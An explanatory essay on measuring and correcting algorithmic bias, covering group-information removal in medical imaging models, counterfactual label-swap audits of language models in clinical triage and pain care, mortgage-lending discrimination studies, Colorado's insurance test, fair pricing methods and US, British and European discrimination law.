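How well models can infer race varies with the type of data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart and race much less well. Any success with race seemed to come from characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

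### What a representation contains

A network's earlier layers convert an image into a list of numbers, called a learned representation, and its final layer computes the score from that list. Training adjusts the earlier layers until the list is useful for the task, without anyone deciding what each number should stand for.

Researchers test whether a representation contains information about group by training a second model, called a probe, to predict group from it. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race. Its AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.86. The same test on a network trained to recognise individual patients gave 0.83. Both networks had kept information about race, although their original training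 was for other tasks. This doesn't show that the first network used race to detect disease.

The first hypertension example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model's representation records only whether a person has hypertension, which 600 of the 1,000 people in group A have and 200 of the 1,000 in group B have. Someone who guessed "A" for everyone with hypertension and "B" for everyone else would be right about 1,400 of the 2,000 people, or 70%. Yet the representation contains only a cause of the illness, and the scores based on it are correct for everyone. Removing the information about group would require altering the representation until nobody could guess better than 50%, which would obscure who has hypertension.

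### Two kinds of removal

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, distinguish two ways of removing group from a representation, which they write as Z:

- Removal across the whole population: the representation has the same distribution in every group. Z ⊥ A
- Removal within each outcome class: among people with the same outcome, the representation has the same distribution in every group. Z ⊥ A | Y

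The final layer computes the score R only from Z. If knowing someone's group A doesn't help to guess Z, it can't help to guess R either. Removing group information from Z across the whole population therefore guarantees unconditional parity, R ⊥ A. By the same argument, removing it within each outcome class guarantees separation, R ⊥ A | Y. When base rates differ, a useful score can't meet both criteria, as the debate over recidivism scores showed, so a developer has to choose between the two kinds of removal.

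A risk score can satisfy either unconditional or conditional fairness even if the network's internal representation still reveals group membership. Removing group information from the representation is therefore a stricter requirement than the fairness criterion it is meant to achieve.

Unconditional parity also puts a floor under the number of mistakes. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of two groups that have the outcome, and let e₀ and e₁ be the shares of each group that a yes-or-no classifier gets wrong. Then any classifier that satisfies unconditional parity has

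e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Parikh and colleagues credit this bound to earlier papers from 2019 and 2022. The bound follows from counting. If 30% of a group is ill and the classifier flags 20%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, the share flagged can't differ from the share who are ill by more than the error rate. Parity makes the share flagged the same in both groups, so the two error rates must add up to at least the difference between the two base rates.

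Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. A classifier that flags 20% of each group must miss at least 10 ill people per 100 in the first and raise at least 10 false alarms per 100 in the second. If it flags 10% of each, it could be right about everyone in the second group, but it would miss at least 20 people per 100 in the first, two thirds of those who are ill. In both cases, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, but this minimum doesn't determine how the errors are divided between the groups.

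### What removal did in practice

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on five standard tabular datasets: American incomes, Dutch occupations, crime in American communities, credit card defaults in Taiwan, and the COMPAS data. Across 1,800 training runs, they varied how much the groups' base rates differed, how strongly the method enforced removal, and several technical settings. Another 60 runs used chest X-rays to detect fluid in the lungs (edema) or an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

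The table shows results after the researchers dropped half the positive cases from the group where the outcome was already rarer (women, for the X-rays), which widened the difference in base rates. Each cell lists the results for the ordinary model, then for removal across the whole population, then for removal within outcome classes. The parity gap is the difference between the two groups in the share that the model flags.

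| Dataset | AUC | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch occupations | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
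| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Removing group information across the whole population nearly eliminated the parity gap on every dataset. On the Adult data, the gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.28 to 0.40 and the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.79. On the Dutch data, probes of the representation could hardly predict group across the whole population after removal (an AUC of 0.52), but among people with the same outcome they did slightly better than before (0.79, up from 0.77). The method had made the groups' overall distributions match despite different base rates by pushing apart people from different groups who had the same outcome.

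Removing group information within outcome classes lowered AUC by at most 0.03 and reduced the error-rate gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 records.

Parikh and colleagues argue that removing group information across the whole population damages separation. The error-rate gap grew on the first four datasets but shrank on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. One possible reason is that parity and separation are nearly compatible when base rates are close. If base rates differ by 10 points, and a network flags 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones in both groups, the shares of each group it flags differ by only 5 points. Removal was also less complete on the X-rays, where probes for group membership still reached 0.62 to 0.64.

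The X-ray networks became less well calibrated. For edema, the average prediction had been off by nearly the same amount for men and women, but after removal across the whole population, the two errors differed by 10 percentage points. This supports the warning that removal can create new bias, though the bias here was in calibration rather than error rates.

The researchers attribute the drop in AUC to the bound on errors, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Converting each ordinary score into a percentile within the person's own group, as the US Employment Service did with test scores, would also achieve parity while leaving the order of people within each group unchanged. The AUC for both groups together would still fall, but probably by less than the drop from 0.90 to 0.71 on the Dutch data. The bound was also far below the errors that occurred. It is zero when base rates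 are equal, yet the ordinary COMPAS model's two error rates added up to 0.74.

Removal within outcome classes also has the advantage that it still works when base rates change. If an illness becomes rarer in one group, the model flags fewer people there, so parity is lost but the error rates stay equal. When Parikh and colleagues trained models on equal base rates and tested them on very unequal ones, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 with removal across the whole population. With removal within outcome classes, the error-rate gap stayed small (0.05 before, 0.03 after). The error rates stay equal only if ill people in each group still look the same to the model as before.

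It also has a drawback when "ill" covers a range of conditions. If 60% of the ill patients in one group have severe disease and 30% in the other, the representations of ill patients can have the same distribution in both groups only if some severe cases in the first group are represented like mild cases in the second. A doctor who relied on the score could then underestimate how ill those patients were.

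### Shortcuts

The main argument for removal is that a network may use group as a shortcut. If a disease is more common among Black patients at the hospital that supplied the training images, a network can improve its predictions for that hospital by detecting race instead of getting better at detecting signs of the disease. At a hospital where the disease is equally common in all groups, the same network would overestimate Black patients' risk. Gichoya and colleagues add that radiologists could not catch such errors from the images, since they can't see race in them. A hospital that records race could still find the errors by checking calibration within each group.

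Parikh and colleagues agree that shortcuts are a danger, but they deny that being able to predict group from a representation is evidence of a shortcut, because signs of disease can also reveal group, as hypertension does in the example. They recommend reducing the information about group to the minimum needed for accurate and fair prediction, rather than to zero. They also suspect that removal helped in earlier studies because it was incomplete and so acted as a milder correction.

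Their own results give some support to the worry about shortcuts. Probes could identify a patient's sex from the ordinary X-ray networks with an AUC of 0.98, even among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing information about sex within each outcome class cut this to about 0.6 and lowered the AUC on the medical task by only 0.01, so most of that information was unnecessary for the diagnosis. These figures don't show whether the ordinary networks had been using it. They also may not apply to race, since the X-ray experiments compared only men and women.

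A direct test would be to change a patient's group, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score changes. Parikh and colleagues point out that this is hard with images, because changing the group might also change anatomy or how a disease appears, and someone has to decide which of these should stay fixed.

### Swapping labels in a patient's record

When the input is text, researchers can change only the stated group in a description of a patient and compare the language model's answers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) starts from a case with no personal details and adds a single phrase, such as one saying that the patient is uninsured, without altering symptoms or vital signs.

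Omar and colleagues published a large audit of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. The largest difference was in mental health assessments, which the models recommended about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

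A sixfold difference is not trivial, although with so many answers even trivial differences can be statistically significant, and Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions only "occasionally".

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a newer audit, found almost no evidence of bias in 58,080 answers from 17 models, some of them run with several settings. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, identified by an explicit label or a name. The researchers compared each identity with a White man who had the same case, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.

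On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in pain ratings in 237 of 238 comparisons. The opioid results were less precise, and could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid in 9 of 238 comparisons. Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected only for the tests on the same model and outcome, and all six favoured Black patients. Differences between models were much larger. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

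The two audits don't necessarily conflict. Omar and colleagues' most striking results concern sexual orientation, income and housing, which Young and Matthews didn't test. Young and Matthews also cite a 2026 audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority but race, language and insurance did not. Young and Matthews' cases limited how much bias could appear in some models, because about half of the model configurations offered an opioid to nearly every White man. A clinician had judged an opioid appropriate in all 50 cases, so their audit couldn't test whether models wrongly offer opioids to some groups more often than others.

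Audits like these also have to allow for chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When given the same prompt twice, one small model changed its pain rating 35% of the time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by Young and Matthews, swapped patients' gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases, and five commercial models changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their answers. In another study that Young and Matthews cite, six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when given an identical prompt. Chance could therefore explain most of the 9.9% rate, but probably not most of the 43.8% rate.

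An audit's results can also depend on which names it uses. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. When the comparison used only the other name, Todd Walsh, the difference almost disappeared. An audit with one name per group could have reported the effect of a single name as a racial difference.

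### What a label swap can't detect

A label swap tests conditional parity when the model is permitted to use everything else in the record. Any model that omits the group label passes automatically. A hospital could therefore pass by deleting the label from every record, even if the remaining text revealed the patient's group and the model used that information. Young and Matthews cite research in which the inputs to nine language models still revealed people's identity after the researchers had removed it from their résumés, and other research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

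The test also cannot detect unfairness already in the record. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, changed the wording of medical notes instead of the patient's group, and kept the medical facts the same. A neutral note might say that a patient still has 10/10 pain, while the altered version says that he "is insisting" on it. Other changes blamed patients for missing treatment or described them in degrading terms. All nine models tended to recommend less care when the notes contained such language, and one sentence was enough to change their decisions. The effect was far larger than that of race, gender, age or name. Asking the models to reason for longer reduced it somewhat, and having them first rewrite the notes in neutral language reduced it less.

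Suppose that doctors express doubt about pain in 30% of their notes on group A and 10% of their notes on group B, and that a model responds to the doubt in the same way for everyone:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that express doubt | 30% | 10% |
| Strong painkiller recommended, neutral notes | 80% | 80% |
| Strong painkiller recommended, doubtful notes | 50% | 50% |
| Strong painkiller recommended, all notes | 71% | 77% |

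Swapping the group label doesn't change the model's output, so the model passes the test. Patients in group A still get strong painkillers 6 percentage points less often, even when their pain is the same. Missing tests, unrecorded family histories and late diagnoses can have the same effect.

Failing a label swap doesn't prove unfairness either. If group adds information about the outcome, the most accurate answer will change with the label. *EQUITRIAGE* left out pregnancy and conditions such as ovarian and testicular complaints because swapping the patient's gender would have made those cases implausible. To find the 6-point gap in the example, a hospital would have to run the model on its own patients' notes and compare recommendations by group. To judge whether the gap was justified, it would also need a measure of the patients' pain that didn't come from the doctors who wrote the notes.

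## Mortgage and insurance decisions: which variables may be held fixed

People who study lending from the outside have usually had to compare applicants on whatever lenders disclosed, whereas a hospital can check a model against everything in its own patients' notes. For more than 30 years, researchers have added variables to one such comparison, of how often American lenders reject mortgage applicants of different races. The racial gap in rejection rates has shrunk as they have added variables, but adding more doesn't always make the comparison fairer.

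### Boston, 1990

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American lenders to report their mortgage applications. The reports for 1990 were the first to include each applicant's race and the lender's decision, and they showed that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White ones. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

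The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked 131 local lenders for 38 more facts about each Black or Hispanic applicant and about a random sample of White ones. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) analysed 3,062 of these applications. Lenders had rejected 28.1% of the Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3% of the White ones, a gap of about 18 percentage points.

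The lenders were partly right, because Black and Hispanic applicants on average had weaker credit histories and borrowed more relative to property value. But in a logistic regression that included these and other factors, the coefficient for race was still 0.68, an odds ratio of 1.97.

The size of the remaining gap depends on which group's characteristics are held fixed. The 1992 paper used the characteristics of White applicants, and estimated that lenders would reject 17% of minority applicants with these characteristics, compared with 11% of White applicants, a gap of 6 percentage points. The version published in 1996 used the characteristics of minority applicants. According to Boston Fed (2020), lenders rejected 28% of minority applicants but would have rejected 20% of White applicants with the same characteristics, a gap of 8 points.

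Minority applicants with flawless records were almost certain (97%) to get a loan. But fewer than a fifth of all borrowers had such records, and lenders could decide which flaws to overlook. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders overlooked more flaws for White applicants.

### Nationwide data without credit scores

From 2018 the public data included debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, but the government still withheld credit scores to protect applicants' privacy. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) used the new data for the news site The Markup. Its regression included race and 16 other variables and covered 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional home loans, which the government does not insure.

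Martinez reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to reject Black applicants as similar White applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander, and 1.4 for Latino applicants. These are odds ratios, so they somewhat overstate the differences in likelihood. If lenders reject 10% of White applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 means they reject 16.7% of similar Black applicants, or 1.67 times the White rate.

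The banking industry objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association also complained that the analysis excluded government-insured loans, which are meant for borrowers with lower scores and small down payments. The first objection had some merit, because the median credit score among applicants for the most common type of conventional loan was 35 points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants. Lenders also cited credit history in 33% of their rejections of Black applicants and 21% of their rejections of White applicants.

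The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) replied that the government's own analysis had found racial gaps even among applicants with the same credit score. This shows credit scores don't explain the whole gap, but not how much of the 1.8 they explain. The regression also sorted debt-to-income ratios into only four bands. Applicants in the top band (50% and above) had about 46 times the odds of rejection of those in the lowest. A band that broad can leave part of the effect of debt in the race coefficient, as the age bands could in the COMPAS regression.

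### Adding credit scores and the software's advice

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, economists at the Federal Reserve, could use the confidential version of the data. Their paper *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024) covers almost 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including government-insured ones. They had credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the software that most lenders consult. This software predicts defaults and checks whether a loan meets the rules of the relevant government-backed programme. It is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, and lenders can ignore its recommendations.

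Lenders rejected 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White ones. Bhutta and colleagues estimated these gaps relative to White applicants, in percentage points:

| Held fixed | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender and other variables | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

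Adjusting for the software's advice widened the gap for Asian applicants, because the software rejected them slightly less often than White applicants but lenders rejected them more often. If the remaining 2-point gap for Black applicants were entirely due to discrimination, it would account for about 13,500 rejections over the two years.

Bhutta and colleagues think that 2 points is too high an estimate of discrimination. Even among applicants who matched on the recorded variables, the software rejected Black applicants 1.5 points more often than White ones. Since the software doesn't use race, it must have been responding to something missing from the data, such as savings. The unexplained gap was 0.7 points at the third of large lenders that were most lenient towards White applicants, but 3.8 points at the strictest third. The researchers infer that strict lenders have tougher requirements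 on the missing factors, and that Black applicants meet those requirements less often.

The larger gap between Black and White rejection rates at strict lenders could reflect either hidden risk or discrimination. With an average White rejection rate of 8%, lenient lenders would reject about 4.5% of White applicants and strict ones about 17.6%. If every lender discriminated equally, multiplying a Black applicant's odds of rejection by 1.25, the gap would be 1.1 points at lenient lenders and 3.5 at strict ones, close to what Bhutta and colleagues found.

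The gap was no larger where a few lenders dominated the market, and it rose to 3.9 points among online fintech lenders, which rely less on human judgement. Both findings are evidence against prejudiced loan officers as the main cause, though a lender's automated rules can also put one group at a disadvantage. In a survey of successful borrowers, Black borrowers were nearly 10 points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. Lenders often cited incomplete or unverified applications as the reason for the otherwise unexplained rejections, so worse service may have caused some of them.

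The fall from 8 points in Boston to 2 nationwide probably reflects some real progress, as Bhutta and colleagues conclude. But the difference doesn't measure that progress exactly, because the Boston figure covers one city and combines Black and Hispanic applicants, and the two studies controlled for different variables.

### Too few controls and too many

Leaving out a variable that legitimately affects the decision can make a fair lender look biased. The banks complained of this error, called omitted-variable bias. The legal scholar Ian Ayres described the opposite error, included-variable bias, which occurs when a regression meant to detect discrimination holds fixed a variable through which the discrimination operates.

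Munnell and colleagues faced this problem with private mortgage insurance, which borrowers with small down payments usually need. Applicants whom the insurer rejected almost never got a loan. If insurers discriminated, holding their decisions fixed would hide the effect on borrowers, while leaving those decisions out would attribute the insurers' discrimination to lenders. Munnell and colleagues held the decisions fixed because they were studying lenders, and found that leaving them out changed the coefficient for race little.

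In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) estimated the gap between Black and White rejection rates using different sets of controls and different kinds of model. Every estimate showed a higher rate for Black applicants, but the largest gap was more than six times the smallest. Controlling for the property's county reduced the gap, but rejecting people because of their neighbourhood, known as "redlining", is generally illegal. Holding location fixed could therefore hide this illegal practice.

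Elzayn and colleagues cite Ayres's rule that the choice of controls depends on the legal question. A test for disparate treatment should include anything that plausibly influenced the lender, because the question is whether race made a difference beyond the lender's other reasons. Disparate impact concerns whether those other reasons were good enough, so a test for it should include only variables with a plausible business justification, and a lender that passes the first test can fail this one.

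### Adjusting for risk

Deciding which variables are justified one at a time is difficult, since a credit history may contain both useful and irrelevant information. In 2018 Jongbin Jung and colleagues proposed a method called risk-adjusted regression. For mortgages, it would have two steps:

- Estimate each applicant's risk of default from all the available information.
- Compare rejection rates between groups among applicants with the same estimated risk.

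The second step can be a logistic regression with only two predictors:

log odds of rejection = b₀ + b₁ · group + b₂ · estimated risk

If b₁ is above 0, lenders reject members of the group more often than others who are equally likely to repay. In terms of conditional parity, risk is the only variable that may be held fixed here. Other variables count only as far as they help predict default.

Suppose every applicant has a 5% risk of default, but a lender rejects 30% of applicants from one district and 10% of everyone else. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B live in that district, the lender rejects 22% of group A and 14% of group B. Holding district fixed removes this 8-point gap, but holding risk fixed does not, because every applicant has the same risk. The percentages are the same as in the first hypertension example, but district, unlike hypertension, is unrelated to the outcome.

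The method needs good estimates of risk, which are hard to get because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If lenders also use relevant information that the researcher doesn't have, omitted-variable bias returns. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend checking how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result. Repayment is also an imperfect measure of whether a loan is worth making, because profit depends on more than default.

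Elzayn and colleagues didn't use this regression, but two of their other comparisons also depend on default risk. In one, they ranked applicants by estimated risk to see who would have received loans if lenders had approved only the safest. Black applicants were slightly over-represented among those who did get loans. In the other, they looked at people who had sent nearly identical applications to several lenders and received both an approval and a rejection. Among these borderline cases, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White ones, the opposite of what one would expect if lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard.

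A third comparison suggested the opposite. Among people with several near-identical applications who got a loan and repaid it, Black borrowers were 6 percentage points less likely to have had all their applications approved. Like ProPublica's, this comparison conditions on the outcome, so it doesn't show that lenders treated equally risky applicants differently. The comparisons based on default risk are more relevant to that question, though none shows whether some lenders discriminate while others favour minority applicants.

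### Colorado's test for insurers

Colorado has tried to make this kind of comparison a routine check on insurers. Its 2021 law, SB21-169, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft test for life insurers.

Life insurers generally don't record race, so the draft told them to infer it from each applicant's first name, surname and address. The method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people with the same surname and updates it:

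P(race | names, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 0.43. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in the applicant's area, the odds rise to 0.43 × 2 × 3 = 2.6, a probability of 72%.

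The insurer would then compare approvals and premiums across the inferred groups. The draft allowed it to control only for age, sex, tobacco use, the type of policy and the amount of cover. If a difference was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in the premium per $1,000 of cover, further tests would examine whether the outside data contributed to it.

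The short list makes included-variable bias less likely but leaves out most medical information. If hypertension were more common in one group, an insurer that assessed everyone's health accurately could still exceed the threshold. This matters less in a first screening than in a final verdict, as long as the second stage can recognise a legitimate medical reason.

Errors in the inferred race favour the insurer. Suppose the true gap in approval rates is 6 points, but a fifth of the people classified as Black are White and a tenth of those classified as White are Black. If these errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap is 6 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 4.2 points, which is too small to trigger further testing.

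Colorado adopted separate rules in 2023 on how life insurers must oversee and document their use of outside data and algorithms. It extended those rules to car and health insurers in 2025, when the statistical test was still a draft.

### Three ways to set a price

An insurer that failed such a test would have to change its prices, and actuaries have proposed several ways to do it. Suppose a car insurer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers. Powerful cars cost it $200 a year more in claims than ordinary ones, and men cost $200 more than women with the same kind of car. Of the men, 600 drive powerful cars, compared with 200 of the women. These are the annual prices before expenses and profit:

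| Pricing method | Man, powerful car | Woman, powerful car | Man, ordinary car | Woman, ordinary car | Average gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use sex | $700 | $500 | $500 | $300 | $280 |
| Omit sex | $650 | $650 | $367 | $367 | $113 |
| Fixed weights | $600 | $600 | $400 | $400 | $80 |
| Remove correlation with sex | $560 | $640 | $360 | $440 | $0 |

When the insurer omits sex, the powerful car becomes a partial proxy for sex and adds $283 to the price instead of $200. Lindholm and colleagues' fixed weights bring this amount back to $200. Both methods satisfy conditional parity if the type of car is a permitted variable.

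The last method, sometimes called an orthogonal model, first subtracts from each predictor the part that sex predicts. A man's car then counts as powerful only relative to other men's cars. Of these methods, only this one achieves unconditional parity in the averages, with men and women paying the same average price. It does so by violating conditional parity, since a man pays $80 less than a woman with the same car even though he costs $200 more to insure.

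Boonen and colleagues compared several such methods, using a traditional actuarial model and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost predicted claims more accurately but increased the disparities. The orthogonal model was best at equalising prices between groups, while another method was best at treating similar customers alike.

They then used a search algorithm to combine the models and find prices that could not improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. They picked the prices with the best overall balance of accuracy and three kinds of fairness. This gives an insurer a clearer view of its options, but the balance depends on how much weight each criterion gets, which the insurer or its regulator still has to decide.

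### What the law lets a company justify

A lender can't defend disparate treatment by showing that race helps to predict default. Bhutta and colleagues note that the U.S. Fair Housing Act has banned disparate treatment since 1968, whether the motive is prejudice or profit. Disparate impact is easier to defend. A lender whose stricter credit requirement excludes more Black applicants can argue that the requirement is a business necessity because it reduces defaults.

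US federal guidelines on hiring start from unconditional rates. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the data used by Bhutta and colleagues, lenders approved 82% of Black applicants and 92% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths test.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of such claims low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the other main law on discrimination in lending. The executive order doesn't stop rejected applicants from suing under the Fair Housing Act, because it can't overturn the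 Court's reading of that law.

British law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but Sargeant and Magnusson warn against treating the British and American rules as equivalent. Direct discrimination in Britain does not require a bad motive, and a real difference in risk is generally not a defence. Removing the protected characteristic may not prevent direct discrimination either, because the courts treat an exact proxy as the characteristic itself, as they did with a rule based on the state retirement age when that age differed for men and women.

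Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In Sargeant and Magnusson's example, a lender rejects people for using an Android phone. The lender would have to justify this rule if it put a protected group at a disadvantage, which would be hard if phone type did little to predict repayment. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore seem too quick to conclude that the rule would be lawful because income and spending habits aren't protected characteristics.

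Sargeant and Magnusson also propose judging a model by whether its errors differ between groups, since the law can allow for real differences in risk, but there is less reason to allow for mistaken estimates of them. Sex is an exception in insurance, because European law doesn't let insurers charge men and women different premiums even when the risk estimates are accurate. Insurers could do this until 2012, but the European Court of Justice ended it. Boonen and colleagues warn that unisex prices can attract too many customers from the group that costs more to insure.

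The ban would also rule out the orthogonal prices in the car example, because an insurer would need to know a customer's sex to choose between $560 and $640. A European insurer could still charge more for powerful cars if it could show that they lead to larger claims, even though most people paying the higher price would be men.
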